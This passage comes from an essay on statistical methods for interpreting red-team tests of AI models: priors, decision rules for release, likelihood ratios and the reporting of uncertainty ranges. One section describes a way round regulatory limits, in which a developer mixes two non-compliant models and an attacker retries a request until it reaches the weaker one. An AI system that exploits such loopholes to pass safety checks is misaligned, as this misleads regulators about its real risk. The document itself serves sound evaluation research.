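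The models succeeded on 42% to 49% of coding tasks. Their success rates on the reading tasks were mostly between 82% and 91%, but GPT-4o scored only 55% on RACE-H, so its overall reliability depended heavily on the pattern of use. Based on the recorded scores, GPT-4o's success rate in the reading domain is 87% when RACE-H makes up 10% of the tasks and 59% when RACE-H makes up 90%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change lowers the rate only from 89% to 85%.

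The published results for GPT-4o are inconsistent, though. Its recorded scores and the stated weights give an overall success rate of about 0.68, but the paper reports an expected reliability on the next task of roughly 0.80 to 0.87 for all four models. It also describes GPT-4o as the second-best model on RACE-H, where its recorded score is the lowest of the four. Either the RACE-H scores or the graphs must be wrong, so the comparison of GPT-4o with the other models is unreliable.

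Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared HIP-LLM with other methods using simulated data for a system with a known success rate of 0.586 and four subdomains of 100, 500, 1,000 and 300 tasks. The table gives the results when each method used the correct usage weights.

| Method | Posterior median of the success rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate uniform priors | 0.578 | 0.549 to 0.606 |
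| Separate priors centred on the true rates | 0.580 | 0.554 to 0.604 |
| HiBayES | 0.575 | 0.546 to 0.601 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.574 to 0.582 | 0.545 to 0.610 |

All the methods gave nearly the same answer. The priors in HIP-LLM's set moved the median by less than one percentage point, while the 90% interval was more than six points wide. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of tasks, and a single reasonable prior would have worked almost as well. The second method had an unfair advantage because its prior was centred on the true answer, which an assessor can't normally arrange.

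With ten times as many tasks, the differences should have become smaller still, but some of the medians printed for these larger samples conflict with their intervals. With the correct weights, HIP-LLM's medians run from 0.578 to 0.580 while its 90% interval starts at 0.583, and a median can't lie below the 5% point of its own distribution. The same conflict appears when the weights are slightly wrong. HIP-LLM's intervals agree closely with those of the other methods, so the mistake is probably in the medians, and HIP-LLM's very small error with weights based on dataset size (at most 0.0006) is not evidence that it is more accurate.

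One further experiment changed the definition of success by allowing Claude Sonnet 4.5 three tries at each of 257 programming tasks. This raised its success rate from 47.1% to 49.4%, and the two envelopes overlapped substantially. In red-teaming, extra tries would instead raise the failure rate, because they help the attacker. In another experiment, the model answered 300 questions in one continuous session, so the tasks were no longer independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues represented this dependence by raising the assumed success rate from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945. That changes the average but not the correlation between tasks, so it doesn't test how much correlation would weaken the evidence.

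### The distance from rare failures

The recorded failure rates in these experiments run from 9% to 58%, and even the lowest is nine times the red team's threshold. The smaller simulation had 1,900 tasks and about 800 failures, enough that the prior makes little difference to the result. A red team with 50 clean trials has almost no such information, so the narrow envelopes in these experiments give little indication of how wide its range would be.

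The credal set would also have to change. In most of the experiments, a and b run from 1 to 12, so the highest expected success rate in the set is 12/13, and every prior has an expected failure rate of at least 7.7%. The set excludes the view of someone like A, who has good reasons to expect a failure rate of 0.1%. Both c and d run from 1 to 25, so the average strength of the prior can be anything from 0.04 to 25 observations.

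If the red team treated its 50 clean trials as a single subdomain and used this box, the probability that the failure rate is at most 1% would range from almost 0 to above 0.99. The low value comes from a fairly strong prior under which most tasks are likely to fail. The high value comes from an extremely weak prior that puts nearly all its probability on failure rates close to 0 or 1, so 50 successes almost rule out the rates close to 1. The red team would learn almost nothing from using this box, although the same box changed the median by less than a percentage point in the simulation.

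Dividing the attacks into subdomains could help, since clean results for one kind of attack would then support the estimate for another. How much they help depends on ν, and clean results provide little information about it. If no attack of any kind succeeds, the data can't show whether an unusual kind would have behaved differently. The analyst would have to set the limits on ν from other evidence, such as how much earlier models' failure rates varied between kinds of attack.

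The usage weights are also a problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish reliability in ordinary use from security, which concerns people who deliberately try to cause harm. A developer can use its logs to estimate the mix of tasks that ordinary users bring. But an attacker looks for whatever works and repeats it, so a kind of attack that made up 1% of past traffic could make up most of the traffic soon after someone finds that it works.

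## Deciding on release when the posteriors disagree

However wide the posterior range is, the developer eventually has to release the model or hold it back. For an assessor with a single prior, the choice depends on one posterior probability and the relative severity of the two possible mistakes.

### The cut-off for a single prior

Suppose a needless delay, which means holding back an acceptable model, costs 1 unit, and releasing an unacceptable model costs L units. Correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the posterior probability that θ is at most the threshold, the expected cost is L(1 − p) for releasing and p for delaying. Releasing is at least as good when L(1 − p) ≤ p, which rearranges to

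p ≥ L/(1 + L).

Kaur applies the same rule, written in terms of odds, to red-team results, and *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) derives it for approving manufacturing processes.

For L = 10 the cut-off is 0.91, and for L = 100 it is 0.99. After 50 clean trials, with L = 10, A releases the model and B and C do not. Changing L does little to make them agree. B (0.40) and C (0.15) would not release the model even if the two mistakes were equally bad (L = 1), while A would have released it before the first trial for any L up to about 23,000. With L = 10, A would still release it after five failures in 50 trials.

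### Five rules for a set of priors

Rules for sets of priors are easier to compare if we replace losses with utilities. Let delay have utility 0, releasing an acceptable model 1, and releasing an unacceptable model −L. The release cut-off for each single prior stays the same. For L = 10, the expected utility of release is 11p − 10. After 50 clean trials, this is 1.0 for prior A, −5.6 for B and −8.3 for C.

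Four of the rules below are compared in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018). The fifth, minimax regret, uses the difference between what an act yields and the most that any act could have yielded given the truth. The last column gives the number of clean trials after which each rule allows only release.

| Rule | Acts it allows | After 50 clean trials | Clean trials needed for release |
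|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The act whose lowest expected payoff is highest | Delay | 381 |
| Minimax regret | The act whose highest expected regret is lowest | Delay | 369 |
| E-admissibility | Any act that is best under at least one prior | Both | 381 |
| Maximality | Any act, unless one alternative is better under every prior | Both | 381 |
| Interval dominance | Any act, unless an alternative's lowest expected payoff is above its highest | Both | 381 |

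The worst-case rule is called Γ-maximin for payoffs and Γ-minimax for losses, where Γ is the set of priors. Here the developer compares 0 for delay with C's −8.3 for release, and so waits until even the lower posterior probability reaches 0.91. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the same rule.

Regrets in this problem equal the original costs. The highest expected regret is 8.5 for release, under C, and 1.0 for delay, under A, so minimax regret also favours delay. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with the worst-case rule, although the two agree only in special cases. With L = 10, they disagree only between 369 and 380 clean trials. If the two mistakes had equal costs, they would disagree after 50 clean trials. The worst-case rule would still favour delay because C's probability is below one half, but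 minimax regret would favour release because A's expected regret from delay (1.0) is larger than C's from release (0.85).

Minimax regret can also lead to a compromise if the developer may release the model to only some users. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) allows such fractional choices in medicine. In the red-team example, releasing to a share 1/(1 + L) of users, or 9%, has an expected regret of 0.91 under every prior, slightly below the 1.0 for a full delay. This assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. That assumption fails for help with a weapon, since one malicious user among the 9% may be enough to cause the harm.

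The other three rules allow both acts because one is better under A and the other under C. These rules always agree in this problem, since delay has the same expected utility under every prior, but they can differ when there are more options. Troffaes gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. The options include a bet that pays 4 on heads, one that pays 4 on tails, one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a certain payment of 2.35. The worst-case rule selects the certain payment. E-admissibility excludes it because it isn't the best option at any probability of heads, but maximality keeps it because no single bet beats it at every probability in the range.

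Interval dominance is weaker still. Suppose the developer could add a monitoring system that improves the payoff of release by 0.5 whether or not the model is acceptable. Release without monitoring is then worse under every prior, but interval dominance doesn't exclude it, because the two ranges of expected payoff overlap. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* proves that interval dominance is the only one of these rules that can permit an act that is strictly worse in this way.

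With a single prior, the choice of rule does not matter. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note that the worst-case rule, maximality and E-admissibility then all reduce to maximising expected payoff. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about minimax regret.

### Planning the number of trials

If the whole posterior range lies above the cut-off, all five rules favour release, even if the assessors still disagree about the exact probability. If the whole range lies below it, all five favour delay. If the range straddles the cut-off, the decision depends on the prior, and the developer can work out in advance how many trials would change that.

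B's probability that the model is acceptable after n clean trials is 1 − 0.99^(n+1), which reaches 10/11 at n = 238. C's probability doesn't reach 10/11 until n = 381, when B's is 0.98. So with L = 10, only A would release before 238 clean trials, A and B would release between 238 and 380, and all three would release from 381.

| Assessor | Clean trials needed, L = 10 | Total trials needed with one failure, L = 10 | Clean trials needed, L = 100 |
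|---|---|---|---|
| B | 238 | 399 | 459 |
| C | 381 | 526 | 644 |

Raising the number of trials from 50 to 200 would take 150 specialist-days at one trial a day and would change nobody's decision if all the trials were clean. Running 250 trials could persuade B but not C. If the developer needs C's agreement and can't run 381 trials, it would do better to look for evidence about C's prior.

The plan also has to allow for an acceptable model failing by chance during testing. A model with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 68% chance of completing 381 trials without a failure. At 0.5%, which is still acceptable, the chance is only 15%. A developer that expects a rate near 0.5% should budget for the number of trials required when one or more failures occur. Otherwise it will probably end up with an acceptable model that it cannot release.

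This kind of planning requires priors and a value for L. Li and colleagues' stopping rule requires neither, but the number of sessions depends on what the testers find, so nobody can set it in advance.

### One extreme prior can govern the result

One objection to the worst-case rule is that the most pessimistic prior in the set can block release by itself. Suppose a fourth assessor shares C's mean of 10% but holds it ten times as firmly, with a Beta(20, 180) prior. Adding this assessor raises the number of clean trials needed for release from 381 to about 2,400. If the set contains every possible prior, the rule becomes Abraham Wald's older minimax rule, which ignores probabilities and considers only the worst outcome. The developer would then never release anything, because no finite number of clean trials rules out an unacceptable model. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision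 Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limiting case for machine-learning predictions.

The permissive rules have the opposite weakness. After five failures in 50 trials, E-admissibility would still allow release, because release is best under A's prior. A developer that wants to release can then cite the one assessor who agrees.

One reply is to consider the worst case only among hypotheses that the data support reasonably well. Löhr and colleagues keep only the distributions whose likelihood is at least a chosen fraction of the highest likelihood. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) look for "cautious but plausible" hypotheses to bound the probability that an AI's action will cause harm.

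This remedy is risky for a red team if it removes whole priors. A's prior gave the clean result a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.073 for C's and 0.020 for B's. If a prior had to reach at least a tenth of the highest probability to stay in the set, only A's would remain, and the developer would release after 50 trials. Like the other ways of dropping priors that predicted the results badly, this one always favours the optimists after a clean result. It is safer to demand good reasons for each prior before testing. If C's reasons are good, the worst-case rule is meant to let C block the release. The Beta(20, 180) prior should be left out if nobody can defend it.

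Using a worst-case rule can also count caution twice, because L already reflects the judgment that a bad release is worse than a delay. Anyone who set L high because they distrust the priors should lower it before applying the rule.

### Changing course after the results

A rule for sets of priors can recommend a plan before the trials and later recommend abandoning it. One example uses minimax regret with L = 10 and three possible plans for the red team's 50 trials.

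| Plan | Expected regret for A | For B | For C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always release | below 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Never release | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Release only after a clean result | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Before testing, the third plan is the best of the three. But after a clean result, the same rule selects delay, because the expected regret from release is 8.5 under C, compared with at most 1.0 for delay. The choice changes because the probability of a clean result under C is only 0.073. Before testing, the regret of 8.5 is multiplied by that probability and so counts for only 0.62, but after a clean result it counts in full.

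*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) calls the two versions *ex ante* and *conditional*, and finds little consensus on which to use. According to *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, "Gamma minimax" usually refers to the *ex ante* version. For release decisions, the conditional version seems easier to defend. Following the original plan would mean releasing a model that B and C both think is probably unacceptable, and that release would be just as harmful even though C didn't expect a clean result. The developer should choose a version before the trials so that it can't switch later to the one that favours release.

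The worst-case rule can also make free information look harmful, a criticism Chandler cites from the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld. Consider the auditor for whom the probability of a weakness is exactly 1/2, but would dilate to the whole range from 0 to 1 on learning which dataset a model used. Suppose release has a payoff of 3 without the weakness and −1 with it, and delay has a payoff of 0. Before learning about the dataset, the auditor values release at 1 and recommends it. After learning which dataset was used, whichever it was, the auditor's lowest expected payoff from release is −1, so the auditor recommends delay. An auditor who follows this rule should therefore give up almost 1 unit of payoff to avoid being told.

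### Elga's case for sharp probabilities

The philosopher Adam Elga makes a more general objection, arguing in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational person always has a single, exact probability for every claim. His argument uses two bets, adapted here to the red team's model. The first loses $10 if the model is acceptable and wins $15 if it is not. The second wins $15 if the model is acceptable and loses $10 if it is not. The bookmaker announces both bets in advance and offers the second immediately after the first, so nobody learns anything in between.

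Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Someone with an exact probability p that the model is acceptable will want the first bet if p is below 0.6 and the second if p is above 0.4, so they will accept at least one. But under E-admissibility, each bet is optional for someone whose probabilities run from 0.15 to 0.9999, so they can refuse both and end up with nothing. Elga considers this irrational because refusing both is certain to leave them worse off than accepting both.

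Elga then rejects the likely repairs. Betting on the midpoint of the range (0.58 here) would solve the problem, but evidence too vague to justify an exact belief is also too vague to justify an exact betting price. Another repair narrows the range each time the person acts, but then choosing to wear a raincoat would make someone more confident of rain without any new evidence. A third requires the person to accept the second bet because they refused the first. Elga replies that the second bet has the same consequences whether or not the first was offered, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

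Chandler found a gap in this argument. Someone who uses the worst-case rule and thinks ahead will accept both bets. After accepting the first, they would accept the second, because the two together guarantee $5, while the first alone has an expected loss of almost $10 under A's prior. They can foresee this, so accepting the first bet is worth $5. If they refused the first bet, they would also refuse the second, which alone has an expected payoff of −$6.20 under C's prior, and would gain nothing.

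Chandler's general proof assumes that the person knows they will follow the same rule later and that their beliefs about the model won't change. Even under these assumptions, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can allow someone to refuse both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has since accepted in an erratum that some rules for sets of priors forbid refusing both.

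Sud (2014) divides the argument for precise beliefs into two premises: beliefs should be precise if no acceptable decision rule exists for imprecise ones, and no such rule exists. Most critics reject the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends their position by comparing imprecise beliefs with goods that cannot be ranked against each other. Such goods also cause trouble in sequences of choices, but few people conclude that all goods must be comparable. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a robust choice properly depends on its context and may break the usual consistency conditions.

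As the critics point out, a problem with acting on a belief doesn't show that the evidence supports an exact number. But Elga's example gives good reason not to treat every permitted act as equally sensible. A developer using a permissive rule needs some way to keep its choices consistent, and the worst-case rule provides one in this case.

The argument also doesn't affect most uses of a posterior range. Elga points out that requiring exact probabilities does not by itself require everyone with the same evidence to hold the same one, but adds that accepting the first requirement without the second may raise difficulties. A, B and C each hold an exact probability, so they meet the first requirement, and a range from 0.15 to above 0.9999 still accurately summarizes their views.

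### When the developer knows more than the regulator

So far we have assumed that the person deciding on release has no better information than the assessors. But a regulator often faces a developer that has run private tests and knows much more about θ. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can use that knowledge without seeing it.

In their model, developers pay a fee to enter the market and choose a licence from a menu. The licence determines how much they can earn for a given test result. The regulator wants every developer with a non-compliant model to expect a loss under any licence, and every developer with a compliant one to expect a profit under at least one, so that only those with compliant models choose to enter.

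A licence for the red team's model might allow earnings of 1.65 times the fee if 50 trials are clean, and nothing otherwise. The factor is 1/0.99⁵⁰, so a developer with a failure rate of exactly 1% would break even on average. A developer that knows its rate is 0.1% expects 1.57 times the fee and enters, while one that knows its rate is 3% expects 0.36 times the fee and stays out. The regulator needs no prior for θ, because each developer acts on its own knowledge.

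Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions of test results is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, so a failure rate of exactly 1% must count as non-compliant. Convex means that every mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. This is necessary because expected earnings from a mixture are a weighted average of the earnings from its parts. If a regulator classed a mixture of two non-compliant models as compliant, it couldn't let the mixture recover the licence fee without also letting at least one of the two models recover it.

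A single limit on θ passes this test, but a checklist of separate limits may not. Suppose the regulator sets limits of 1% each for biological and cyber failures. One model has a biological failure rate of 1.5% and no cyber failures, and another has the reverse, so each breaks one limit. A service that sends each request to one of them at random has a rate of 0.75% for each kind and meets both limits. Singh and colleagues regard such mixing as a way round the rules, since neither model has improved. Whether it is depends on what the rules are for. Ordinary users of the mixed service face the lower rates, but an attacker can keep retrying a request until it reaches the model more likely to fail on it.

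The regulator can close the loophole by also prohibiting every mixture of non-compliant models. In this example, the combined failure rate would then have to be below 1%. A developer could not release a model that fails at 0.6% on each kind, even though it meets both of the original limits.

The credal set in this theorem contains distributions of test results that break the rules, whereas the red team's contains priors over θ. The result therefore doesn't settle the dispute between A, B and C, and it helps only if the developer has better information than they do. It also assumes that developers maximise expected profit and that the licence can impose a real loss. A developer that doesn't know its own failure rate also has to rely on a prior, so it would enter if it held A's prior and stay out if it held C's.

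## Should evaluation reports publish the range?

The case for printing the posterior range in a red-team report has five premises:

1. Readers need to know how probable it is that the failure rate is acceptable, and that probability requires a prior.
2. With few trials, the probability depends strongly on the prior.
3. No single prior has authority, and the developer has an interest in the choice.
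4. A single posterior probability hides this dependence.
5. A range, printed with its credal set and the data, serves readers better than the alternatives.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the answer depends on the prior. For priors like those of A, B and C, a rough guide is the number of clean trials multiplied by the threshold. The prior largely determines the answer when this product is about one half, as in the running example, and hardly matters when it is about five. The argument for a range therefore applies only to small tests, or to larger tests for very rare failures. The other premises are more open to dispute.

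### Deciding without a probability

A regulator can make a defensible decision without a prior. For example, it could approve a model only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is no higher than 1%, which takes 299 trials with no failures. A model with a failure rate above 1% then has less than a 5% chance of approval regardless of anyone's prior, and its developer gains nothing by arguing about priors.

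Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, report a test of a fault detector in this form. Before the test, they set a 20% tolerance for false detections. They found none in 20 components of a simulated system, which gave an upper bound of 13.9% on the false detection rate, so the detector passed. Four more components had produced too little data to test, and Zhu and Chang count these as abstentions, not successes. Beside each kind of result, they also print an inference it does not support, such as reading the 20% tolerance as a guaranteed rate of false alarms.

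The approval rule limits how often an unacceptable model passes, but it doesn't limit the share of approved models that are unacceptable. That share also depends on how many of the submitted models are unacceptable. Suppose every acceptable model has a failure rate of 0.1% and every unacceptable one has a rate just over 1%. The chance of 299 clean trials is then 74% for an acceptable model and 5% for an unacceptable one. If nine out of ten submitted models are unacceptable, 38% of approved models will be too, compared with less than 1% if only one in ten is. A regulator therefore needs a prior for the share of submitted models that are unacceptable in order to estimate the share of approved ones that are.

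The rule is also of little use when the test is small and delay is harmful. After 50 clean trials the bound is 5.8%, so the regulator refuses approval, however good the other evidence about the model is. Someone who wants to weigh the harm of a needless delay against the harm of a bad release needs a probability. The first premise is therefore true of readers who weigh these harms case by case, but not of those who apply a fixed testing rule.

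### Reporting the strength of the evidence

Kaur proposes another way to leave the prior out, which is to publish a *likelihood ratio*. This number shows how much more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. Kaur compares an elevated failure rate, p₁, with an acceptable rate, p₀, that is half as high. For n clean trials, the ratio is

[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Readers multiply their own prior odds on the elevated rate by this ratio to get their posterior odds. A ratio close to 1 means the test provided almost no evidence.

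Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a result with no failures has a ratio of 0.77. A reader who started with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate from 0.50 to 0.44. No result from 520 prompts could be more reassuring. Kaur calls this limit the *evidential ceiling* of a test. Evaluators can calculate it before running any prompts, and they cannot raise it by reanalysing or reformatting the results.

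The table gives the number of clean trials that would reduce the odds on the elevated rate by a given factor.

| Reduction in the odds | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The red team's 50 clean trials are fewer than any entry requires. Their likelihood ratio for 1% against 0.5% is 0.78, almost the same as AdvBench's for 0.1% against 0.05%. For some failures, no feasible test would be enough. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds of an elevated rate against a rate half as large when the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur wants developers to admit this for such failures and to say what other evidence they are relying on.

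Better attacks can raise the ceiling. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert's attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time if the risk is elevated and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. One clean campaign then has a ratio of 0.11. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to match that at a failure rate of 0.1%. The campaign must also succeed much less often against acceptable models. If it succeeded against them 85% of the time, five clean campaigns would provide less evidence than one did before. Evaluators can measure the success rate for elevated risk on a model known to be dangerous. The rate for acceptable risk is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

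In one of Kaur's comparisons, with 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the lower rate, because evaluators should expect about five failures at a rate of 1%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model. At the rarer rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure does count against the model. It multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 1.54, a larger change than a clean result produces.

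### What the ratio leaves to the prior

The ratio does not include the prior odds. If a bad release does ten times as much harm as a needless delay, a ratio of 0.78 justifies release only for a reader whose prior probability for the elevated rate was 0.11 or less. Readers whose priors fall on opposite sides of that figure will still disagree about release after seeing the ratio.

Someone also has to choose the two rates. For the same 50 clean trials, the ratio is 0.78 for 1% against 0.5%, 0.28 for 3% against 0.5%, and 0.005 for 10% against 0.1%. A developer who wants the test to look powerful can choose the last pair. Whoever chooses the rates is assuming how badly an unacceptable model would behave, and a prior expresses the same kind of belief.

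When the question is whether θ is above or below 1%, each side covers many failure rates. To get a single likelihood ratio, an analyst has to average the likelihood over the rates on each side, using weights from the prior. The clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by 0.61 for A, 0.087 for C and 0.015 for B. The assessors therefore disagree by a factor of about 40 about the strength of the evidence, in addition to disagreeing about the prior odds.

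The likelihood ratio is still a good tool for planning a test, and a test whose maximum likelihood ratio is close to 1 would be hard to justify. Kaur's reporting template is useful too. It has 22 fields for each category of harm, including the trial unit, the exact counts, a bound adjusted for clustering, the success rate on a model known to be dangerous, and the strongest claim that the test supports. In that last field, the red team could enter only an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The correlation between trials can't be estimated from a test with no failures, so the team would have to enter an upper limit on it from other evidence.

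### Whose prior goes into the report

If the developer chooses the prior, its interests may influence the choice. With A's prior and L = 10, it would release the model without testing it. The developer could honestly hold a prior like A's, since it knows its safeguards well and has spent months repairing the weaknesses it found. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, describes several ways policy analysts express more certainty than they can justify. One is to choose assumptions that lead to a predetermined conclusion. Another is "dueling certitudes", where analysts publish contradictory predictions from different assumptions. A and C would be doing this if each published a single posterior without mentioning the other's.

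A regulator could prescribe one prior for everyone, such as B's uniform prior. This would remove the developer's discretion and make results from different developers comparable. But with a fixed prior, the posterior depends only on the numbers of trials and failures, so it adds no information to those counts. For a clean test, requiring a posterior probability of 10/11 under the uniform prior is the same as requiring 238 trials. That may be a good rule, but an informed reader has no reason to adopt the uniform prior's 0.40 as a personal opinion about the model.

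Defaults can also enter an analysis less visibly. Long (2025), in *Embracing Ambiguity*, suggests asking stakeholders what harm rate they expect and how sure they are, and finding a Beta prior that matches each answer. If a stakeholder gives only a mean and a rough width, the method sets the prior's strength, a + b, to a default such as 2 or 5. Suppose C had said only that about 10% of attacks would succeed. After 50 clean trials, a strength of 2 would give a probability of 0.88 that the model is acceptable, and a strength of 5 would give 0.70. C's actual prior has a strength of 20 and gives 0.15, so either default would have misreported C as believing that the model is probably acceptable.

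A prior estimated from earlier models would have much more authority. If evaluators had measured the failure rates of 50 comparable models with the same attack procedure, the spread of those rates would be a natural starting point for the next model. A and C would then disagree less. But Kaur describes published estimates of harm rates for leading models as sparse, and the underlying rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as contested and largely unmeasured. Until developers publish enough exact counts to build such a record, the third premise holds.

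### Can readers work it out for themselves?

Anyone who has the counts can apply their own prior, and with a Beta prior the calculation takes one line in a spreadsheet. If a report states "0 failures in 50 independent trials", a statistician can compute the posterior from any prior, even if the report also prints A's 0.9999.

Most people who read evaluation reports are not statisticians, and there is evidence that officials update their beliefs badly without help. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 policymakers, aid practitioners and researchers, mostly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme, then assigned them again after seeing new results. A sensible reader's average should end up between the starting belief and the new result. Among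 participants whose answers suited the analysis, only 55% of responses met this standard. The rest moved away from the evidence or overshot it.

Disclosing the counts is essential, but readers also can't learn from them what other informed people believe. An official who starts out trusting the developer may calculate a probability of 0.95 and stop there. Seeing that C gets 0.15 from the same data, and why, could lead the official to question that trust.

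Manski makes a similar argument about the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicts the effect of each bill on the federal budget as a single number. In 2017, it predicted that a bill to repeal part of Obamacare would cut deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests publishing a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the possible outcomes. Manski (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis*, writes that policy analysts routinely make exact predictions and rarely express uncertainty.

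The usual objection to publishing a range is practical. When Manski presented early work on bounds in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski considers three defences of this view. The first is that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but the evidence for this is weak, and people's ability to cope seems to vary a good deal. The second is that a single assumption makes decisions simpler, and the third is that a shared figure helps people coordinate. Manski accepts that these benefits can exist in limited contexts, but simplifying a decision can make it worse if the certainty is unfounded.

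An interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile comes from a single probability distribution, so Manski's own work on bounds is a closer parallel to a posterior range. In that work, the analyst first reports what follows from assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, then shows what stronger assumptions would add. A red-team report can follow the same order, giving the counts and the confidence bound first, then the range and the result for each prior. Manski also argues that officials can make reasonable choices directly from interval predictions.

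### How people respond to numerical ranges

Developers may worry that a range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. People read a short news-style text about a topic such as unemployment or migration. Some saw only a figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a sentence saying the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

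| Added to the figure | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence about uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

These pooled effects are in standard deviations. The range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it, while the vague sentence reduced both kinds of trust more. In another experiment, on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the headline rate of 3.9% made the number seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust.

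*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same from a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The range did not significantly change trust in the source. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, a range did not significantly lower trust, even for forecasts. No format increased trust in either study, so developers shouldn't expect publishing a range to make readers trust them more.

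Individual reactions vary more than these averages suggest. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that in a group of earlier studies, 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Safety researchers seem to prefer verbal caveats to numbers, although verbal caveats are less effective. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found a substantial discussion of limitations in nine of ten alignment papers. In a separate audit, eight papers scored close to zero for structured and quantified statements of the remaining risk. Both samples are small, but they suggest that replacing verbal caveats with numbers would be a real change in practice.

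These experiments support publishing ranges in general, but most of the ranges that van der Bles and colleagues tested surrounded a central estimate. In one experiment, some participants read only that unemployment had fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000, and they trusted the numbers less than people who saw a single figure. When the text also gave the central estimate of 116,000, the same range did not significantly reduce trust. The posterior range from 0.15 to above 0.9999 has no natural centre, so readers may trust it less.

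Readers may also overlook how wide the range is. Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of a range and found no significant difference in how uncertain the number seemed to readers. Such a reader could treat 0.15 to 0.9999 much like 0.90 to 0.95. That would have done little harm in the BBC article, but here the first range leaves the release decision open and the second nearly settles it. A report should therefore state in words what the width means for the decision.

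### How officials respond

Vivalt and Coville found a similar weakness among officials and researchers. They randomly attached narrow or wide confidence intervals to their results, and participants responded less to the difference in width than Bayes' rule requires, although this was statistically significant in only one of three main comparisons. Participants also gave more weight to good news than to bad. In a simulation based on these biases, a typical participant who had read six studies had a 95% interval 31% narrower than it should have been.

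Participants in the survey also divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's allocation would be carried out. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less and further research 5.7 points more. This result is more encouraging, because when a red team has 50 clean trials and a wide range, more testing is often the right response too.

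Vivalt and Coville also found that people responded better to information about precision when it was given as a sample size rather than as the equivalent confidence interval. In a choice experiment, Nakajima (2021) found that US education officials prefer larger studies, which suggests they pay attention to sample size. Both results are reasons to put "0 failures in 50 trials" at the top of the entry.

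Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, in *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, tested three ways of presenting a range to 217 policymakers at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. The policymakers first gave probabilities for four levels of warming by 2100, and only 18% gave probabilities that added up to 100%. Each then saw one of three charts of climate models' forecasts for a specified path of emissions. The first chart showed the average and the central 90% of forecasts, the second added the outliers, and the third showed every model as a dot.

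Most policymakers stayed closer to their earlier beliefs than to the forecasts, and 18% did not change their beliefs. Those who saw every model moved their beliefs further towards the forecasts. The type of chart made no significant difference among 140 business students, so the effect may not apply to every audience. A red-team report can follow the third chart by printing the posterior for each named prior as well as the two ends of the range. This would also give readers some reference points within a range that has no central estimate.

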